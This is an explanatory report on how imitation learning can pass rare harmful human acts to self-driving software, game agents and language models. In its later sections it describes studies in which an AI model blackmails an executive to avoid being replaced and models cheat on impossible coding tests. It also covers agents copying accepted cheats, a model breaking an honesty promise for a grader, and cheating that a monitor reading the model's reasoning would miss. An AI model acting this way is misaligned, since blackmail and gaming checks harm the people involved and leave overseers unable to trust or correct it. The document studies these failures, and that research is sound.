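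Tesla's stronger evidence is its crash record. In North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and people may switch FSD on when driving is easy. A driver was supervising and could correct some of the software's mistakes. Even if the reduction is real, it doesn't show that copying people's offenses contributed to it. The software could be safer overall because it never gets tired, even if its rolling stops add a little risk.

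Predictability is a much better argument for matching the speed of highway traffic than for rolling through a stop sign. Tesla's 2020 rolling-stop feature worked only when the software detected no relevant moving cars or people nearby, so a full stop would have surprised hardly anyone. The feature's main benefit was saving a few seconds and making the ride smoother. Speeding in a school zone may suit the drivers behind, but the limit exists to protect children, who have less experience of how people actually drive.

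A full stop also protects people the driver hasn't noticed. Someone who rolls through an empty intersection has usually looked first and relies on what they saw. An imitator can copy the roll perfectly while seeing less than the person did. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated its investigation of crashes in poor visibility. The Associated Press reported that in these crashes Tesla's cameras had not detected hazards and the software had not alerted drivers quickly enough. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes under review.

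## Game-playing agents trained on video of human players

Behavior cloning learns which action people take in each situation, so it needs a record of their actions as well as the video. A car can record its driver's steering and braking, but most video of people playing games shows only the screen, without the keys and mouse movements. Researchers have found ways to recover these missing actions, so agents can now learn from tens of thousands of hours of play that people uploaded for other reasons.

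An agent trained on video of human players reproduces a rare harmful act, such as attacking a teammate, only if a player recorded and uploaded it, the researchers' filters kept the video, the key presses recovered from the video were right, and the agent learned the act. Each of these stages can make the act rarer or more common than it was among players.

### Recovering the missing key presses

OpenAI built an influential early system for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a world of blocks. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe three steps:

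1. Paid players play the game while a program records the screen and every key press and mouse movement. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. An inverse dynamics model learns from the recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It then labels about 70,000 hours of online video.
3. The agent learns by behavior cloning to predict the inferred actions from past frames alone.

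The second step needs much less data than the third because the inverse model can use later frames. If a block of a tree vanishes, the player was probably holding down the attack button just before. The agent has to act before it sees the result, so it has to predict what the player wanted. The inverse model takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds, and Baker and colleagues generally keep only its labels for the middle half, which have context on both sides. It reached 90.6% accuracy on key presses in recordings held back from training. In a smaller experiment, 100 hours of recordings, worth about $2,000, gave agents that were about as good.

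Latent-action methods start without any recorded key presses. One network compares successive frames and produces a code for what changed. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Training them together makes the code carry whatever helps that prediction. The agent then learns to predict codes, and a small set of labeled play is used to match codes to keys. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) give the examples of LAPO, which learned from 8 million frames of simple games, and Genie, which learned from 30,000 hours of video. They point out that the actions these methods learn need not match the keys that players pressed.

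The code may not have a separate value for a rare act. If it has only eight possible values and the act causes one in 100,000 of the changes on screen, giving the act its own value would barely improve the average prediction. The act will probably share a value with a common act that looks similar, and the agent will then treat the two as the same act.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) read players' actions directly from video. Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained software to read the buttons, with 96% accuracy per frame. They then masked the picture so that the agent could not copy the actions from it.

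### What players upload and what filters keep

People upload only some of their play. A player who cheats in an online match may keep the recording private to avoid a ban, while one who shoots a teammate as a joke may share the recording. So some harmful acts can be rarer in uploaded video than in actual play, and others more common.

Researchers filter the video, usually for reasons unrelated to harm. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected videos with words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse" in the title or description. They wanted footage that resembled the agent's test conditions, in which it would play alone. This left about 270,000 hours. A classifier then removed segments with logos, webcam pictures or other game modes, which left 70,000 hours.

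Rejecting multiplayer video removes most attacks on teammates, although a multiplayer video would still get through if its uploader didn't mention the other players. Attacks on Minecraft's computer-controlled villagers remain because they also happen in single-player games.

In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for simple 3D games on public video and gameplay from paid players. A commercial AI model checked each video's title, description and thumbnail for relevance, then cut introductions and other scenes without gameplay. The paper describes no filter for aggression or cheating. Shooting a teammate is gameplay, so footage of it would presumably stay in the training data.

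For a larger successor, described in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) asked experienced players to record only active play and collected more than 8,300 hours. Because these players knew the recordings were for someone else, they may have behaved better than anonymous players do, just as participants in the die-roll experiments lied less when the experimenter could see the result.

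These agents can only press keys and move the mouse, so they cannot install cheat software, but they can learn its effects from video. Suppose a player uses software that snaps the aim onto an opponent. The video shows the view jumping to the target, and the inverse model infers the mouse movement that would have caused the jump. The agent then learns this movement as if a person had made it. The training data would therefore include aiming that no unaided person could manage, and an exact imitator would no longer be limited to the kinds of behavior that people can produce.

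Current agents would probably copy such aiming badly. Both Video PreTraining and the 2026 successor to Pixels to Play sort mouse movements into ranges that are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so an agent that copied a large snap would land only roughly on target.

Other cheats show opponents through walls. If the video doesn't include that display, the player seems to walk straight toward a hidden opponent for no reason. The agent can copy the confident walk without knowing where the opponent is, just as the pharmacist's imitator lacks the pharmacist's prior knowledge of a customer's allergies.

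### Clips of extreme moments

Players often share the most dramatic moments of a game instead of the whole session. Suppose that when a teammate walks into view, players shoot the teammate once in 1,000 times. Suppose also that they are 50 times as likely to share the moment if they shoot. Among the shared clips of such moments, the share with a shooting is

(0.001 × 50) / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999) = 0.048,

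or 4.8%. An agent that copied these clips perfectly would shoot teammates 48 times as often as the players do.

This happens because the players chose the clips by what they did in them. If a collection instead favors tense final rounds, whatever the players do in them, the share of players who shoot a teammate in a final round stays the same. Behavior cloning learns the probability of an action given the situation, so the extra examples only make its estimate of that probability more accurate. However, the agent must be able to see that it is in a final round, or it may play ordinary rounds the same way.

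An engineer could correct for the first kind of selection by weighting the clips, as in the accelerated crash tests, but would need information beyond the clips to choose the right weights.

NitroGen's data are much less concentrated on action than a highlight reel, since the videos average 1 hour and 50 minutes. But Magne and colleagues found that an agent trained on all the data predicted doing nothing too often, so they kept only the segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. These made up 55% of the data. If every attack happened in a segment they kept, this filter would make attacks about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as frequent per hour.

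The choice of players may matter more. All of NitroGen's video came from 818 creators, about 87 hours each before filtering. If one of them had habits found in only one player in a million, that player would supply about 0.1% of the data. Action role-playing games also make up 35% of the hours, so fighting is probably more common in the data than in games as a whole.

### Rare keys and average accuracy

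An overall accuracy such as 90.6% reveals little about rare actions. If players press a key in 1% of frames, a model that never predicts it is right about that key 99% of the time. The F1 score exposes this failure. For each key it is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of presses the model correctly detects, FP the number it invents and FN the number it misses. A model that never predicts the key scores zero. Macro-F1 is the average over all keys, with each key counting equally however rarely players use it.

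Pillai and colleagues trained small inverse models on the racing game Trackmania and the first-person action game Cyberpunk 2077. They measured accuracy and F1 on five keys.

| Measure | Trackmania | Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.938 | 0.911 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.793 | 0.617 |
| F1, forward | 0.920 | 0.786 |
| F1, left | 0.869 | 0.571 |
| F1, brake or back | 0.688 | 0.710 |
| F1, right | 0.870 | 0.543 |
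| F1, space bar | 0.618 | 0.473 |

Accuracy was almost the same for Trackmania and Cyberpunk 2077, but macro-F1 was much lower for Cyberpunk 2077. In Trackmania, the space bar had the lowest score. Players press it only once per run because it sends the car back to the start.

These models were trained on only about 25 minutes of Trackmania and an hour of Cyberpunk 2077, so larger ones should do better. But Pillai and colleagues cite similar gaps in other models. MineWorld, a simulator of Minecraft, scores about 0.80 for moving forward or backward and 0.50 for dropping an item. VideoAgentTrek, which infers actions from videos of people using computers, scores 0.78 overall but only 0.14 for "press" actions.

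More data can't fix every error, because the video sometimes shows too little to identify the player's action. In Trackmania, braking in mid-air has no immediate visible effect, and the model missed it. In Cyberpunk 2077, the model sometimes labeled a player who was backing away as moving forward.

In ambiguous cases, the inverse model may predict what players usually do. Pillai and colleagues compared their best inverse model for Trackmania with an agent trained to play the game. The agent could not see future frames, yet its F1 for the steering keys was about 0.8, against 0.87 for the inverse model. They suggest that the inverse model had partly learned the players' average behavior instead of inferring each action from the screen, but say this needs further testing. If they are right, some rare acts are mislabeled as common ones before the agent starts training. A mode-covering loss couldn't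 recover them, because it covers only what is in the labels.

The way researchers turn probabilities into labels also affects how many key presses the labels contain. Pillai and colleagues count a key as pressed if its probability is above 50%. Suppose the model correctly gives a key a 20% chance of being pressed in each of 1,000 moments. The labels would contain no presses, although players pressed the key about 200 times. Baker and colleagues instead draw each label at random from the model's probabilities, according to their training formula. This would keep about 200 presses but put many of them at the wrong moments.

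Rare harmful acts can use common keys, though. In Minecraft, players attack villagers with the same mouse button they use to chop down trees, and they hold it for about 60 frames to collect a single log. The inverse model was trained on many thousands of examples of this button in use and doesn't need to identify the villager, so it would probably label the attack correctly. The label is more likely to be wrong if the act barely changes the picture or uses a rarely pressed key, as throwing away a teammate's supplies does.

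### What the agent learns from the labels

A perfect imitator would perform each act as often as it appears in the training labels. Real game agents have fallen far short of this, even for very common behavior. Minecraft players do nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of Baker's agent often did nothing in more than 95%. The researchers solved this by removing frames without an action from the training data, which made every other action about 1.5 times as common in the data.

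Behavior that takes many steps is harder to copy. A skilled player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table, the workbench for building most tools. Baker's paid players made 5.44 of them an hour and the agent made 0.19, about one twenty-ninth as many. Some of the gap may exist because the agent learned from videos of other players. But an agent that made one ruinous mistake in every 500 actions, on average, would complete 970 actions only 14% of the time. Hitting a villager takes a single click, so imitation errors should suppress elaborate harmful acts much more than simple ones like this.

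Players can spell out offensive messages in blocks, and an agent could learn this from their videos. Baker and colleagues expected the behavior to be rare enough that the agent would be unlikely to reproduce it. They are probably right about long messages, because the agent seldom finishes long tasks. Rarity alone is a weaker reason to expect this, since an accurate imitator that plays for long enough will still do rare things.

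An agent can also produce combinations of actions that no player used. Baker and colleagues imagine a situation in which half of players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each key separately would press each of the four keys half the time. It would produce one of the two real combinations only one time in eight, and the rest of the time it would do something else, such as dropping the item while moving forward. The researchers therefore had the agent choose most of its keys together.

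*Pixels to Play* describes another source of error. Players hold keys down for many frames, so an agent can predict well by repeating its last action without looking at the screen. If such an agent attacked once by accident, it might keep attacking. Yue and colleagues hid past actions from the agent to prevent this copying. In the 2026 project, they showed the agent its past actions again because this made its behavior more human-like. They found that a separate network for choosing keys and much more data greatly reduced the copying.

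They also had people watch the agent play and take over when it got stuck or behaved senselessly, then trained the agent on what these people did. This should reduce approximation errors but, like Tesla's count of interventions, it may miss harmful behavior that looks human.

### Later training can bring out hidden behavior

Developers often train a cloned agent further, and this can change how often it does things the training wasn't meant to affect. To improve their agent's basic gathering and building, Baker and colleagues continued training it on 420 hours of paid players building simple houses. It then made 213 times as many crafting tables. They also saw it raid villages more often, though they give no count or explanation. Raiding a computer-run village is a normal part of Minecraft, and a village may have been a convenient source of materials.

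Reward training had an even larger effect. In tests, the original clone never completed all the steps needed to smelt iron. After more cloning on early-game videos and then training with rewards for useful items, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute runs. The researchers think the clone may have had some hidden ability to smelt, because its training videos included players using furnaces.

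The researchers preserved such abilities by penalizing the agent for drifting from the clone, a method developers also use with language models. Without the penalty, progress stopped at simple items, probably because the agent forgot skills before it could use them. The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful skills, so a harmful act that never appears in tests of a clone could also survive until a reward elicits it.

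### One attack followed through every stage

The table below follows attacks on teammates from the players to the agent. All the numbers are assumptions. Players attack a teammate once every 100 hours. They are three times as likely to upload a minute with an attack as any other minute, or 50 times as likely if they share only highlights. Filters keep minutes with an attack 40% as often as other minutes. The inverse model labels 70% of the attacks correctly, and the agent attacks half as often as the labels imply.

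| After this stage | Attacks per 100 hours, ordinary uploads | Attacks per 100 hours, highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Upload | 3.0 | 50 |
| Filtering | 1.2 | 20 |
| Labeling | 0.84 | 14 |
| Agent's own play | 0.42 | 7.0 |

When trained on ordinary uploads, the agent attacks a teammate about once every 240 hours, less than half as often as players do. Training it on highlights from the same players, with the same filters and training method, raises the rate to about once every 14 hours.

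The table leaves out false positives, where the inverse model labels an attack that didn't happen. Suppose it falsely labels an attack on a teammate once in every 50 hours of video, which is one error in 3.6 million frames at 20 frames a second. The ordinary uploads would then have 2.84 labeled attacks per 100 hours, and 70% of those labels would be false. The agent would attack 1.42 times per 100 hours, more often than the players do. When an act is very rare, a tiny rate of false positives can matter more than a large share of missed cases.

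Errors at different stages can also cancel out. An agent that attacks as often as human players do may have learned from video that shows more attacks than normal play, then reproduced too few of them. If developers later improved the copying, the agent would attack more often than the players do.

### Harm to villages in Minecraft

The BASALT competitions offer some evidence about harm by real agents. Competitors build Minecraft agents for tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically. Two of the four tasks, building an animal pen and building a house, take place in a village and forbid harming it. The instructions to the people who recorded demonstrations listed taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers as examples of harm.

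*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports the results of the 2022 contest. Judges watched videos of two players at a time and chose the better one, and the organizers calculated each player's score from these choices. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, and the winning agent scored 0.73. The organizers' baseline agent, trained by behavior cloning, scored −0.32, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35.

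*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides the judges' answers along with 13,928 videos of human demonstrations. In the 1,645 comparisons for the two village tasks, the judges also said whether each player had harmed the village. None of the learned agents analyzed did better than the human experts on this or any other question. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do well only at avoiding harm, presumably because it accomplishes so little.

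These judgments give no sign that cloning made agents gentler than people, but we can't tell from them whether the agents learned the harm from people. Breaking a fence and killing a villager count as the same answer, and an agent that stumbles through a farm while chasing a chicken has harmed the village without copying anyone's aggression. The two human experts also co-wrote the BEDD paper, while the agents learned mostly from other people.

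The demonstrations could supply the missing rate at which human players attacked villagers, but their labels don't record harm. Episodes are labeled successful if the player ended them deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, and 95% meet this standard. Measuring the rate of attacks would require reviewing about 174 hours of video from the two village tasks.

The training method could greatly change how often an agent repeats people's rare actions. The third-placed team gave rare actions extra weight in training because some of them are important, such as pouring out a bucket of water to make a waterfall. With a weight of 100, an action that people take once in 1,000 times would rise from 0.1% to about 9% of the agent's actions. The team based the weights on how common each action was, so a harmful act that used a rare key would also get extra weight. Hitting a villager would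 not, because it uses one of the most commonly pressed buttons in the game.

The second-placed agent searched the demonstrations for the most similar past situation and copied what the player did next, for up to 128 steps. If those steps included an attack on a villager, the agent would repeat it almost exactly, no matter how rare such attacks were in the data.

None of this work reports attacks per hour for both players and an agent trained to imitate them. Baker and colleagues compare their agent with people on crafting, but they describe its village raids only in words. Aggression can be measured, however. *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025) scores traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1, based on game statistics such as the ratio of kills to assists. It uses these scores to train agents by reinforcement learning, without any human play, so its results don't show what an imitator learns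 from people. But researchers could calculate the same statistics for people and for an imitator in the same game.

As with crashes, measuring rare acts would take a lot of play. If players attack a teammate once in 100 hours, estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 38,000 hours of play. Enough copies of an agent running at once can play that much in a few days, and a game company could get the human rate from its server logs.

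## Language models that cheat and blackmail under pressure

Text covers almost everything people do, including fraud, blackmail and panic, while game video shows only what players do in a game. A language model first learns to predict text, which is behavior cloning with words as the actions. To continue a ransom note or a confession accurately, it has to predict what a kidnapper or a guilty person would write next.

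Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarizes Sofroniew and colleagues' study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It explains that developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. Where training leaves a gap, the model may fall back on what it learned about human behavior from text, including how people act when frightened or desperate.

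### The emotion vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding".
2. They had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.
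4. For each emotion, they identified the pattern characteristic of its stories, which they call an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. When the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level and changed nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

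To find out whether a vector affects behavior, the researchers used steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running. If h is the list of activations and v is the emotion vector, steering replaces h with

h + α × v.

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative α weakens it. The prompt and the trained model stay the same, so a consistent change in behavior must come from the added vector.

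Anthropic reports that the vectors come from the text-prediction stage of training and that post-training changes how active they are. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active. These findings don't show that the model feels anything.

### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

In the blackmail test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. The vector returned to normal when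 the model went back to routine emails.

Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation.

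The second test used coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. It then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked for them but not for lists in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed.

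Here too, steering the model toward "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it toward "calm" reduced it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. A supervisor looking for signs of distress in the text would have missed those cases.

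Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may instead track situations, which people happen to describe in emotional language. "Desperate" would then represent something like an agent running out of options, and the model would continue the text as such situations usually unfold. This would explain why steering with "desperate" can produce cheating without any visible desperation. It would also fit an episode in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was trying to prove something unprovable. Activation of its "desperate" vector fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and activation of "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

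Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors during episodes in which the model hid its actions, to see whether the vectors activate at all. This matters for monitoring because an alarm based on emotion vectors could miss dangerous situations that people don't usually describe in emotional terms. On either interpretation, the model could have learned from text what a cornered character tends to do.

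### A common reaction to a rare situation

Few office assistants learn that they will be replaced in seven minutes and that the person replacing them has a secret. Blackmail is therefore extremely rare in office email, but it may be fairly common in text about characters in that situation.

A mode-seeking stage of training does not necessarily remove a reaction that is common in its context, such as a driver's swerve when a deer appears. Blackmail could be common in some scenarios even though the average rate across them is 22%, so the effect of this training depends on how the blackmail is spread among them. The table compares two invented cases, using the sharpening formula at a temperature of 0.5.

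| Rate of blackmail before sharpening | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 22% in every scenario | 22% | 7% |
| 90% in a fifth of scenarios, 5% in the rest | 22% | 20% |

In the second case, the average hardly changes, because blackmail becomes almost certain in the scenarios that provoke it most.

Reward training can remove the reaction if it covers the situation or one similar enough. Some part of Anthropic's later training evidently removed it, since the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail in these tests. But developers can only train for situations they think of, and rare ones are easy to overlook.

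The rate of blackmail in actual use would also depend on how often the situation arose. If a model like the early version handled a billion sessions a day, and one in ten million put it in a comparable position, it would be in that position about 100 times a day and attempt blackmail in about 22 of them.

### Panic in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a less sinister reaction to pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue, a game in which players collect creatures and use them in battles. When its creatures were low on health or on the points they need to use their moves, the model sometimes entered a state the report calls "panic". Its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal them or escape immediately.

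The model's play also seemed to get worse. It normally had access to a "pathfinder", a second copy of Gemini with instructions for planning routes. During the panicky stretches, it sometimes stopped using this tool altogether. This happened often enough that viewers on the streaming site Twitch noticed.

The evidence is informal, because Google gives no count and describes the decline in reasoning as a qualitative impression. The model may also reason worse at dangerous moments in the game because those moments are harder. But panic could plausibly keep itself going, because the model's recent reasoning is part of the text it continues, and after several lines of alarm the most likely next line is more alarm.

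It is less clear who the model was imitating. A model learns from text, where people may panic in emergencies much more often than they do in real life. A perfect imitator of that text would then panic more than real people do.

### Stories about machines

The blackmail test resembles a thriller more than an ordinary day at an office. The emails contain a threat, a secret affair and a deadline, and a novelist who mentions an affair early in a story usually uses it later. Language models also learn from fiction about artificial intelligence, in which machines often fight to avoid being switched off. When the model plays an AI system in such a plot, fictional machines may match its role more closely than real office workers do.

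Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes blackmail by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals first presented the influence of science fiction as proven, then published a correction in October 2026 calling it the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

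The remedy's reported results are consistent with the hypothesis. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic wrote new stories in which AI characters in similar situations choose differently and explain why. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has reportedly scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. But new stories could help even if old ones had not caused the problem. Silicon Canals also notes that later models may have encountered descriptions of the test during training, so they may have learned how to behave in this particular test.

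If the explanation is right, it weakens one of the main arguments for imitation. Cohen and Hutter reason that an imitator of people would not take over the world because no person has, but fictional machines have done it many times. A model that imitates text about those machines is no longer limited to the kinds of things people have done, although it may still lack the ability to carry out what it describes.

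### Cheating after a teammate cheats

AI agents now often work in teams and read each other's work, creating situations that tests of a single agent do not cover. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

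Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. The rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Sharing work can make this situation common very quickly. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and the system accepts every cheat. The chance that at least one of an agent's 15 teammates cheats is

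1 − 0.93^15 = 0.66.

If 94% of the agents that see another agent cheat do the same and 4% of the others cheat, about 64% of agents will cheat in the second round. Each cheat puts other agents in the situation that leads to cheating, whereas the driver's reaction in the deer example doesn't put more deer on the road.

The result looks like human conformity, and Vaid predicted it partly because language models learn from human text. Experiments have found mixed evidence that people cheat more when others do. Vaid's study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have copied the cheat as often.

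Several results suggest that the agents were responding more to what the system would accept than to what their teammates did. Some agents worked alone and had no cheat to copy, but their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and whose instructions didn't say this. Agents also copied a cheat nearly as often when the record labeled it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when the record labeled it as a teammate's (84 of 84).

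A cheat also shows an agent how to pass the test, which it might not have worked out alone. This would explain why some agents copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Permission still mattered. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

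Warnings from honest teammates helped much more if they came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labeled as accepted.

The habit did not always last. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where none of the work had an acceptance label, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

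In all 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Developers train all these models on huge amounts of human text, so the text alone probably doesn't explain why one model always reported the test and another almost always cheated. Later training is a likelier explanation.

### Cheating learned from rewards

Developers often train models on coding tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, it gets the same reward, and training makes the trick more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model could learn it this way even if nobody in its training text had ever cheated.

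This also fits Vaid's results. An agent trained to get code accepted would attend closely to a sentence about how the system accepts code. It could fit the emotion study too. If a model fails several times during training, then cheats and earns a reward, training could link cheating to whatever pattern is active after repeated failure, including the "desperate" vector. That vector would come from human text, but the reward would connect it to cheating.

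In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to aim for what their grader, the automated process that scores them in training, rewards. They used two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task.

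Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but not how models behave, so neither copy could have learned to break the promise by imitating them. The late version also broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents.

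People also change their behavior to suit whoever rewards them, and a model could learn that from text. But text learned before the run does not by itself explain why the difference grew so much during it. The late version might have been better at applying what it had read, though another comparison makes this less likely. In tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues also set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other. The model's responses to those conflicts changed comparatively little during training, while its tendency to side with the grader rose on average.

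This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to break a promise for a reward. It doesn't show how the model behaved before any reinforcement learning, because even the early version had gone through some. The evidence also comes from a version of o3 without safety training, and the trend varied from test to test.

### Comparing models before and after reward training

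The most direct way to tell whether a model inherited its cheating or learned it through reward is to test the model after each stage of training. The cheating is probably inherited if the model cheats as often after learning to predict text as it does at the end of training. If it almost never cheats until reward training begins, the reward is the more likely cause.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) made such a comparison on impossible coding problems like Vaid's. Its two models had each learned a character from written rules. One model's rules were simply assigned, while the other's came with underlying values. Both rarely cheated before reinforcement learning. After training on tasks that rewarded cheating, the model with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the other model 13%. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore did not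 automatically produce much cheating, and both models cheated more when the tasks rewarded it.

The two explanations can also work together. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and its first attempts to cheat may come from an inherited tendency. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts and makes 100,000 attempts during training, it will cheat about ten times, and each time the cheating succeeds, it becomes more likely to cheat again. *SimHack* (2026) examined 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when cheating would rise sharply. The timing also depended on the training method and on chance. For example, cheating was worse when the problems went from easy to hard.

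*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models before fine-tuning, after learning from examples and after reinforcement learning. Cheating rose sharply around the time the models' genuine performance stopped improving or began to fall. This would be expected if models turned to cheating once honest work no longer raised their reward, though cheating could itself have caused the decline.

A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to test, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) avoided this problem in *Gemma Needs Help*, a study of expressions of distress, by writing the beginning of a response, having the model continue it and scoring only the continuation. They compared three families of models before and after post-training.

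Before post-training, the three model families, Qwen, OLMo and Google's Gemma, expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Post-training increased the rate in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When given a neutral opening to continue, Gemma produced highly distressed text 2% of the time before post-training and 6% afterward. The rate for Qwen and OLMo after post-training was 0%. The potential for distress therefore seems to come from human text, but post-training determined how often the models expressed it.

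Soligo and colleagues also found that further training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

The same method could show how often a text-prediction model resorts to blackmail or cheats on an impossible task. Researchers would need to count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, since a weaker model may try to cheat and write code that doesn't work. They could also change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. Cheating that disappears when the model thinks the grader rewards honesty is probably an attempt to get the reward. Cheating learned from stories about desperate people should depend less on the grader.

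Cheating and blackmail may have different causes. Reward training is a natural explanation for cheating, because passing a faulty test earns a reward directly. Coding tasks offer no obvious reward for threatening an executive, so human text or fiction is a likelier source of blackmail. But researchers would also need to know how often people in the same position would resort to blackmail before calling it an inherited failure in the strict sense.

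### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Developers want to know how often a model will do harm once millions of people use it, but they can test only a small fraction as many prompts as those people will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a prompt can be risky even if it produces a safe answer in a test. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. If that chance is 1%, a single test will miss the behavior 99% of the time.

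Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
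4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the extreme upper end follows nearly the same pattern, whatever the rest looks like.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has fallen by a factor of 1.5. If the scores follow a straight line, the size of the exponent falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

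| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
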